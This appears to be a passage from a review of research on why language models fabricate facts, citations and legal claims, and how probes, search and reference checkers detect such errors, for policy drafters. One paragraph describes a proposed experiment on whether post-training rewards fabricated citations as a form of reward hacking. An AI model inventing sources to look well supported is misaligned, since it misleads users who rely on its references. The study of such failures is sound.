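The first example uses an obscure name, Michael Batkin. When Claude only had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". Sentences of that form nearly always continue with a sport, so this is a reasonable prediction, but it is worthless as an answer. When a user asked the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

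The diagram for the apology suggests that the model apologised because a group of "can't answer" features outweighed the sports features, which push it towards naming a sport. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group, whatever the question is about. The name "Michael Batkin" activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that group further.

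When the question names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the push towards naming a sport outweighs the push to decline, and the model answers "Basketball".

Most of the interventions fitted this account. When Lindsey and colleagues forced the "known" features on in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But forcing the "unknown name" features on in the Jordan question did not make the model decline. The researchers also had to force features much more strongly than their natural activity, and they infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

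### The paper that Karpathy did not write

When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real, famous and in Karpathy's field, but he did not co-write it. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who is less well known and co-wrote the Anthropic study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

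In the Batson question, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. Forcing the "known answer" features on made the model hallucinate, and the effect grew with stronger forcing. In the Karpathy question, several of the "known" features from the Jordan example were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were inhibiting the refusal. When the team suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually declined.

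So the features that permitted an answer seem to have responded to the name, although the question was about a title. Once the model was committed to answering, a famous paper from the right field was a plausible guess. Policy briefs are full of familiar names. The name of a national audit office or a leading professor will have appeared many times in a model's training data, but the model may have retained none of the office's reports or the professor's articles.

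This is one error in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The circuit also concerns the start of a reply to a direct question, when the model can still generate an apology. Nobody has shown that the same features act when a model writes a brief, where it generates the author's name itself, halfway through a paragraph that it has already begun to support with a citation.

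### The same recognition in Gemma

Similar features exist in other models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) examined the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models with published weights. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the other items.

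They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of item. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues found that changing these features changed the answers. When they raised the "unknown" feature in the smaller model, it declined almost every question about unknown items and also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. When the researchers asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, an invented player, the unaltered model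 declined, but the altered one described a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

These features came from the pretrained model, yet they controlled refusals in the version that Google had tuned for chat. Pretraining had apparently produced the recognition, and post-training linked it to refusing. This supports the view that developers can train models to abstain, since training can build on an existing signal. But the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, and both models are tiny by current standards.

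### A hundred thousand references from memory

The Karpathy example is a single citation, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 for *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models without search access for references on 50 computer-science topics, in batches of 5, 10 or 15 and in eight citation styles. Each reference had to include a title, authors, venue, year and DOI, which left the models little room to abstain.

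The researchers looked up each reference in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and passed doubtful cases to another language model with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93 per cent of them. The table gives the percentage of correct entries when the models had to supply 15 references at a time.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
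|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained only | 10.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, tuned for chat | 9.1 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6.2 | 31.2 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
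| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 10.2 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 3.4 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 13.3 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 3.0 |

Every model was least accurate on the author field, at every batch size. One likely reason is that most papers have several authors, so there are more names to get wrong. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 8.0 per cent of its references wholly right, and 10.5 per cent when it had to supply only five.

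Qwen2.5-32B also got DOIs right more often than titles, so at least 13 per cent of its references combined a wrong title with a correct DOI, which links to a real paper.

Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a batch, dropped sharply at the third and then stayed about level. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use up their most reliable memories first. If so, a brief with a long reference list will contain a larger share of false entries than one that cites two well-known works. Citation style made no measurable difference. The error rate for authors was between 86 and 89 per cent in all eight styles, and the rate for every field varied by less than 4 percentage points across them.

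Qwen2.5-32B got almost no titles right on some topics and over 90 per cent right on others, even though all 50 topics were in computer science, which models' training data covers unusually well.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that training on another model's reasoning damages recall, based on the three "distilled" models, which learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The distilled 14B model did far worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B. The distilled 32B model was worse than its ordinary counterpart on titles, years, venues and DOIs but very slightly better on authors. Chat tuning changed little, as the two Qwen3 rows show. All nine models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose fabrication rates would have to be tested separately.

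### Reading errors from activations

If a model's activations differ when it fabricates, a probe might detect the difference. Studies usually report a probe's success as an AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Ferrando and colleagues found one feature in Gemma 2B, a small chat model, that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown matters. Among the questions the model answered, this feature alone separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73.

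Chen and colleagues fed the finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B with each field tagged, and trained a separate probe to detect false entries in each field. They tested the probes on topics that had not appeared in training. Each probe did well within its own field, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92. On other fields, the AUCs were close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.59, so a probe that detects false authors can't reliably detect false titles. In Mistral Small, the probes also worked within their own fields but carried over better to others, so the separation between fields varies by model.

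Chen and colleagues interpret the near-chance results as evidence that the model represents errors in each field differently. A simpler possible explanation is that names and years consist of very different tokens, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other even if both errors arose in the same way. The year probe also worked best at the second of the model's 64 layers, where little processing has taken place, so it may have learned something as simple as which years tend to be wrong. Since the probes read completed references, they don't establish that the model represented the error before writing it.

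### Turning neurons up and down

A probe shows only a correlation. To look for causes, Chen and colleagues searched the 1.77 million neurons in the layers they studied for those whose contribution predicted errors in a given citation field. They repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples of the data and kept the neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of them. This left between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles). When they shuffled the labels as a control, no neuron passed.

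They then had the model write new references with one field's neurons multiplied by four or switched off. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | Unaltered | Neurons × 4 | Neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
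| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

(The unaltered model scores higher here than in the earlier table because this experiment used only ten topics, two styles and five references per prompt.)

Amplification lowered accuracy in every field, by 25.5 percentage points on average (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with five fields). But there was no matching control that amplified random neurons, and strong interference with a network often damages its output. Amplification also damaged fields it didn't target. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced the share of correct authors to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4 per cent.

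Suppressing the neurons would be useful because it could reduce fabrication without any search. It raised accuracy by 6.5 points for titles and 6.2 for authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Only 100 references were requested in each condition, so the two gains amount to about six references each. The average advantage over switching off random neurons was 8.6 points (p = 0.062).

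That comparison overstates the effect of the selected neurons, because switching off random ones lowered the score on titles by 16 points. Such a large drop from so few of the 1.77 million neurons is surprising and suggests that the measurement is noisy. Suppressing the year neurons also improved results for authors almost as much as suppressing the author neurons did, while results for years got slightly worse. The experiment provides some evidence that particular neurons contribute to false citations, but much weaker evidence that each citation field has its own.

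### Right answers that do not come out

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though its activations contain traces of the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* using PopQA, a set of short factual questions such as where somebody was born. They put 500 questions to each of eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the models answered between 14 and 28 per cent correctly.

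For each failure, they examined the middle layers just before the answer began to see whether the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight decoys, taken from answers to other questions of the same kind. For a birthplace, the decoys would be other places. They decoded the layers with three methods. Depending on the model and the method, the right token came first in 23 to 43 per cent of failures. A control probe trained on random labels put it first in 10 to 15 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. The three methods often gave different results for the same failure, and all three put the right token first in only 10 to 16 per cent.

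Next, they raised the support for the right answer at the final layer to the level typical of the model's successes. The right first token then ranked first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, but only 30 to 38 per cent of failures ended in a fully correct answer. These results do not show that the model already contained the answers, because the experimenters had to supply the right answer to make the edit. The edit was also no more successful where the token had been decodable.

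Changing the prompt format provides better evidence. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied the activity entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when they copied from a different question. Here the model had the information, and the prompt determined whether the model used it. Kim and colleagues would class these errors as semantic illusions.

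(An earlier version of the paper processed the final layer incorrectly. The revision corrects the figures and withdraws a claim that models fall into two groups.)

A drafter who asks again in another format may get the title of the Audit Office report, but only if the model's weights contain it. Otherwise, rewording the request will produce more guesses.

### Ignorance and misleading association

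Errors are easier to detect when a model has learned nothing about a subject than when a familiar subject suggests the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of error. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person also names a city, but the answer doesn't come from any association with her name.

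Researchers gave 12,293 factual prompts to each of two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When an answer was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, the error was classed as "associated". Otherwise, it was classed as "unassociated". Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

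Existing detection methods picked out Llama's unassociated errors with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but its associated errors with AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, the lower end of which is no better than chance. Training the model to decline worked for 82 per cent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that had led to associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the result is true. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from their definition, which requires both to depend heavily on the subject's name. They acknowledge this and report that the similarity persists when they disturb other parts of the computation. The result also fits the Karpathy example, in which a familiar name suppressed the refusal and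 the model gave a paper closely associated with his field instead of one he wrote.

How often each type of error occurs depends on the subject's popularity. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 per cent of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. Among those with the most views, the shares were 34 and 14 per cent. Most errors in a brief on a poorly documented country should therefore come from ignorance, such as the invented 38 per cent of unlicensed wells, and a probe would have a fair chance of flagging them. The false repeal could be an exception, because commentary on Calvenian water law would repeatedly mention the Groundwater Act and the Mining Code together, and a model could turn that association into the wrong legal relationship with no internal sign of the error.

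### Detection in long answers

Most of these experiments used questions that could be answered in a few words. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to those of writing a brief. The team asked models with up to 70 billion parameters for long, detailed answers, including some that required citations and some about landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to label the names, dates and citations in each answer as supported or not, and the team trained probes to predict these labels word by word.

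On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, reached 0.71. Probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones, which is a reason to be cautious about applying results from short-question studies to policy documents.

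The better probe caught 72 per cent of the fabricated items, with false alarms on 10 per cent of the genuine ones. In a brief with 10 invented details and 30 real ones, it would catch about seven inventions and wrongly flag three real details. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score rose too high, but achieving a meaningful cut in errors this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

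The labels contain errors. In a test with mistakes planted in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items. A probe trained on one model also detected fabrications in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's text. This makes the method more practical, but it means that at least part of what the probe detects must be recoverable from the finished text, which weakens the idea that it detects a model's private awareness of making something up. A signal that a probe can detect also may not affect the model's choice of words.

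Obeso and colleagues built their probes to find invented items, and they note that many factual errors are false claims about how real items are related. Their labelling sometimes caught these errors, although they were not its target. In the Calvenian brief, a probe of this kind might flag Aldane and Kosti but would be less likely to flag the repeal, because both laws exist. It was not designed to assess whether evidence about water meters justifies a national regulator. None of these studies examined a model's activations while it drafted a policy document, where a citation, a legal claim and a recommendation may depend on one another.

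## Experiments that ask models for references

Probes require access to a model's activations, which outsiders lack for most commercial models, but anybody can ask a model for references and look them up. Researchers have done this many times since 2023, and the share of references that did not exist has ranged from almost none to nearly all. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked for and what they accepted as a match.

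For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 for short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, such as the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources, and the models produced 636 references in total. Walters and Wilder searched for each one in library catalogues, Google Scholar and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if its title and authors roughly matched, even if the journal or year was wrong.

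By this standard, 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's did not exist. Of the real references, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's had substantive errors, so only about 26 per cent of all GPT-3.5's references and 62 per cent of GPT-4's were both real and correct. Nearly all the fabricated articles named a real journal. Because GPT-4 cited almost twice as many works per paper, its advantage is smaller for somebody who has to check a whole paper. Its papers had about 1.8 nonexistent works each, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

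### Ten models and 69,557 citations

Those two models are now outdated. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten later models without search, mostly the smaller ones in each company's range. The prompts covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. One version of the prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and another asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Each model received every prompt three times.

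Software then compared the references with three bibliographic databases and scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counts references scoring below 80 as hallucinated in the main results and uses a threshold of 65 in a second analysis.

| Model | Citations | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
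| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

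At the main threshold, the rate was 26.6 per cent for AI and language processing, about 40 per cent for biomedicine and climate, and 50.1 per cent for structural engineering. Naser suggests that AI research is easier because so much of it is freely available online. All ten models did worse on recent work (74.1 per cent overall) than on "seminal" work (55.0 per cent). OpenAI's small model improved greatly between generations, while Anthropic's small model got worse. No model produced a citation in the 3,030 responses of a control condition, and Naser concludes from this that the request for references causes the fabrication.

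### What the audit's percentages count

The threshold of 80 is too strict for a count of nonexistent works. A reference with the exact title of a real paper, half the author names and the wrong year would score about 70, and so count as hallucinated. References scoring between 65 and 79 make up 58 per cent of the "hallucinations". When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of them, it found that 71 were real. It also found that 8 of 75 references scoring below 65 (10.7 per cent) were real. If both samples are representative, roughly 17 per cent of the citations in the audit refer to works that don't exist, compared with 42 per cent by the main count. The main rates therefore overstate how often the models invented a work, although Naser describes them as conservative.

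The rates for recent and seminal work are both higher than the overall rate of 42 per cent, and the 74.1 per cent for recent work is higher than even the worst model's rate. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the model totals must include citations from some other, much easier task.

The appendix describes a further set of prompts, in which the model received a list of papers and had to choose five. Naser collected 1,515 responses per model, of which 606 answered the open requests and 303 belonged to the control, so the other 606 probably came from the list prompts. Those would add about 3,030 citations per model. If each response to an open request cited eight papers, the required minimum, the total would be 7,878, which is close to the actual totals for GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5.

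Models seldom invent references when they are given a list to cite from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models cited about ten papers each time from a supplied list, and at most 1.2 per cent of any model's citations were to works not on it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst model in Naser's main results, the figure was 0.36 per cent. Pooling results from the two tasks would therefore lower every model's fabrication rate.

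It would lower GPT-5-mini's rate most of all. If 3,030 of its 3,555 citations came from the lists, it gave only about 525 from memory, less than one per request. If all 406 of its unmatched citations were among those, its rate from memory would be 77 per cent. This is a reconstruction from published totals, but it is enough to make the ranking of models unreliable. The finding that all ten did worse on recent work is more secure, because it compares each model with itself on similar requests. The size of the difference is less certain, because the reported test statistics imply a sample of about 69,000, nearly the whole dataset, so the test and the two percentages seem to come from different sets of citations.

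The control condition also shows less than Naser claims. Its prompt told the models not to cite specific papers or authors, so the absence of citations shows only that they followed that instruction. An official who asks for a brief without mentioning references may still get some, and this audit doesn't measure how often that happens.

Policy templates are harder to satisfy than Naser's prompts. A model asked for important papers on earthquake engineering can name the most famous ones, and Naser told it to cite only papers it was confident existed. A template that requires a footnote for every factual claim gives the model much less choice of sources. The Calvenian brief, for example, needs a source for the share of farm wells without a licence, which a famous paper won't provide. The essays in Walters and Wilder's study were closer to this task, but the model could still choose claims to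 suit the sources it remembered.

### Newer models citing from memory

Larger and more recent models still fabricate references when they cannot use search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabrication rates from 10.2 to 98.4 per cent. Of the responses from the five models released in 2026, 35.3 per cent were fabricated and only 31.8 per cent were correct in every field.

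Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models across all responses, but it answered only about half the prompts. The fabricated share of the references it supplied was therefore about twice as high. Only one other model declined a substantial share of the prompts.

Fabrication rates vary widely among studies of single medical specialties. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations and found that 7 per cent were fabricated. Only 49 per cent were entirely correct, and only 8 per cent of the replies had no errors in their references. In neurocritical care, a much narrower specialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports fabrication rates of 27 per cent for a GPT model and 50 per cent for Grok. The studies used different prompts and models, so the difference in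 rates can't be attributed to the subject alone.

### Famous works and obscure ones

A work's citation count is a rough measure of how often its details appear in training data. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked the 100 results by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist.

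Niimi then measured how closely the model's reference for each real paper matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A tenfold increase in citations was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in this score, and citation count explained 56 per cent of the variation in scores. Accuracy began to improve markedly at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word.

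These thresholds are only rough guides because they come from one model and a small sample in a single field. Niimi also reports that the more-cited half of the sample averaged 1.25 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.73 for the other half. That comparison is partly circular because nonexistent papers have no citations, so all 17 presumably fell into the lower half and reduced its average. Without them, the lower half would average about 1.09. The correlation among real papers is better evidence, but it concerns the accuracy of details rather than whether a work exists.

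Topic familiarity also affects how often models fabricate references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The model fabricated about 6 per cent of the references on depression and 28 to 29 per cent of those on the two less familiar disorders. All three are established research subjects with far more literature than Calvenian wells.

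Obscurity might not fully explain why models fabricate references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether post-training makes fabrication worse by rewarding answers that look well supported. It compares requests for well-known works, requests for real but rarely cited works, and questions for which no correct citation exists. It also compares versions of the same model from pretraining through each stage of tuning. Tuning should make little difference if fabrication depends only on how hard a reference is to recall. But if evaluators reward citations without checking them, fabrication should increase as tuning proceeds, especially for the rarely cited works. The experiment would come close to testing Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading, although it concerns rewards for looking convincing rather than the scoring of abstentions.

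### A figure for poorer countries

*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* (Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested only GPT-3.5, on ten topics, and compared the natural sciences with the humanities. Of the model's 102 citations, 76 were real. Naser's literature review cites this article for a different result, that fabrication rates were above 80 per cent for prompts about lower-income countries in a study of 3,451 citations by four models. A comparison between countries would be useful to policy writers, but the article did not make one.

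Naser's audit of fabricated references therefore misattributes this figure. It may come from another study that Naser meant to cite, but readers can't assess it without that study, so it isn't reliable evidence about poorer countries.

Models are still likely to do worse on countries with little published research. Few reports by a provincial water authority will reach 90 citations, and many are recent. Citation count, recency and topic should all make models do worse on such a report. But these experiments used scholarly papers, mostly in English, and none measured how much worse the results would be for a ministry's publications.

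### Asking several models, or the same one again

Naser proposes agreement between models as a simple check. Titles given by only one model matched a database record 16.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for titles given by two models and 95.6 per cent for those given by three or more. Repetition within one model worked similarly, because a model tends to repeat titles it has memorised and change invented ones from run to run. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs matched 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those that appeared in at least two.

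Naser calls the first result a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, but the baseline for that figure is the 16.5 per cent match rate for titles that no other model gave. Across all citations in the audit, 58 per cent matched, so the gain for someone relying on one model would be much smaller. The supplied lists may also have inflated the results of both checks, because models choosing from the same list will often agree on real papers, and one model will often choose the same papers twice.

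The bigger drawback for policy work is that requiring models to agree favours famous sources. If one model correctly recalls the only study of wells in the Sarn valley and two others don't, the check discards that study. Like Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, it also misses errors the models have learned from the web.

Naser also trained a classifier to spot false references from their text alone. Its AUC averaged 0.83 on references from models excluded from its training data. Hallucinated references tended to have fewer authors, and 5 per cent contained "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of verified ones. A government report usually has one institutional author, so such a classifier might well flag a real one as false.

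### Models with search

Most people who ask a current chatbot for sources use one that can search the web, but there is much less evidence on these systems. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. The researchers gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers, one at a time, and asked for a complete reference.

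The models ran a search for 97 per cent of the requests, yet only 50.9 per cent of the references were right in every field. They got 92.7 per cent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 per cent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Search therefore reduced the models' dependence on memory but did not remove it. For the recent papers, Gemini got 83.4 per cent of fields right and the other two models got about 55 per cent, so the quality of the search system seems to matter a great deal.

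These errors are mostly milder than those in the tests without search: 1.8 per cent of all fields were invented and 10.1 per cent were missing. But the task was also easier, because the user had already found a real paper. The result doesn't measure how often a model with search would invent a source for a claim that has none.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions about Thai law, tests the most recent models. It counts a citation as hallucinated if the law, or the numbered section within it, does not exist. When answering from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2 per cent of their citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Several small models with the same tool still invented up to 24 per cent, because they rarely or never used it.

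A national statute book is a closed collection with an official text, which makes it unusually easy to search. These results suggest that the best models of late 2026 rarely invent a source when they consult a good collection. The findings can't be extended to scattered reports by ministries and NGOs, and a model can still cite a real section that is the wrong one.

### Looking references up afterwards

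The BibTeX study also tested a correction step. After a model had produced a reference with ordinary web search, a program called clibib fetched the official record from a bibliographic service, and the model revised its answer. The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and the revision made only 0.8 per cent of correct fields wrong. When the model had clibib from the start and searched and wrote in one stage, the gains were smaller and new errors were more common (4.8 per cent).

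Part of the improvement may come from the test's design, because the researchers also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers. The program works best with a persistent identifier such as a DOI, which many government reports lack.

Other tools check whether a finished reference is real. Shi and colleagues compared several of them on two sets of references. The first set contained real references and false ones made by altering real entries. The second came from actual manuscripts and contained 2,889 real references and 467 false ones. The table shows how many false references each tool caught and how many real ones it wrongly flagged.

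| Checker | Altered set: false caught | Altered set: real flagged | Manuscripts: false caught | Manuscripts: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the altered set as false, but it flagged nearly half of those in the manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sets give consistent results, which is true of how many false references GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught, but not of the false alarms. Results on tidy test data are therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on a real document. The researchers also found that chatbots told to search for a reference did not reliably do so.

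False alarms matter because most references in most documents are real. In a brief with 40 real references and two false ones, Shi and colleagues' tool, CiteAudit, would probably catch both false ones and wrongly flag two real ones. GPT-5.2 would wrongly flag about 19. An official who has checked 19 false alarms may well start to ignore the tool.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, add a third verdict for when the available evidence can't settle whether a reference is real. On their test set of altered references, GPT-5.5 caught 97 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the real ones. But it identified only 29 per cent of the unresolved cases and labelled most of the others hallucinated. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught fewer than half of the false references. The researchers' own tool, CiteTracer, identified all the unresolved cases, but they had also designed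 the categories.

They also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had identified as fabricated. It labelled 97 per cent as hallucinated and the rest as unresolved. The collection contained no real references, so this test couldn't measure how often CiteTracer wrongly labels real ones as hallucinated.

CiteTracer sends sources outside the academic literature, such as blog posts, straight to the unresolved group, and Li and colleagues left such sources out of the altered test set. Many government reports would probably go to the unresolved group too, so for a brief on Calvenian groundwater, the tool might leave most of the reference list for a person to check.

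CiteAudit and CiteTracer compare a reference's details with records of the work, but neither tests whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Naser's reference to Mugaanyi and colleagues has a real title, real authors and a working DOI, so this kind of checker should pass it.

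## Tests on statutes, judgments and the relations between laws

Journal articles rarely change after publication, but legislatures amend laws and courts overturn judgments. A provision can be real, correctly numbered and accurately quoted, yet useless in a brief because a later act repealed it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors by AI legal assistants, includes invented sources and mistakes about which law takes precedence, such as using a local regulation to override a statute.

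*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) prints false answers from commercial legal research tools beside the correct law, so anybody can check them. One answer cited a paragraph that doesn't exist in Rule 4007 of the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Another said that a California court, in *Doo v. Packwood*, had found a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building potentially unenforceable, when the court had reversed a finding to that effect. One tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the judgment that struck it down. Another claimed that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

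Language models can misstate what a statute contains. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked models about Article 32 of Saudi Arabia's data-protection law, which a later decree had repealed, and two of the four responses described its contents. Alrajeh also asked which article of that law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. The law leaves that deadline to its implementing regulations, but six of nine responses to questions of this type named an article of the law.

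A model can also invent a quotation, as happened in a Deloitte report for the Australian government that quoted a court as saying something it never said.

### Fifteen thousand American judgments

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models get case law wrong, after a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The researchers sampled 5,000 judgments from each of the three levels of US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. All four models are now outdated.

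Dahl and colleagues set 14 tasks. Some asked for basic details, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others asked for a quotation, the outcome of an appeal or the central holding (the legal rule the case established). For nine tasks, the researchers had databases with the correct answers. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. This second method gives only a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

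On the tasks with known answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 per cent of the time and Llama 2 did so 88 per cent of the time. The table shows GPT-4's error rates by level of court. For every task except the one on the central holding, the prompt included three sample questions with answers.

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court | 0% | 49% | 83% |
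| Give the citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Name the author | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Supply any quotation | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| State the central holding | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

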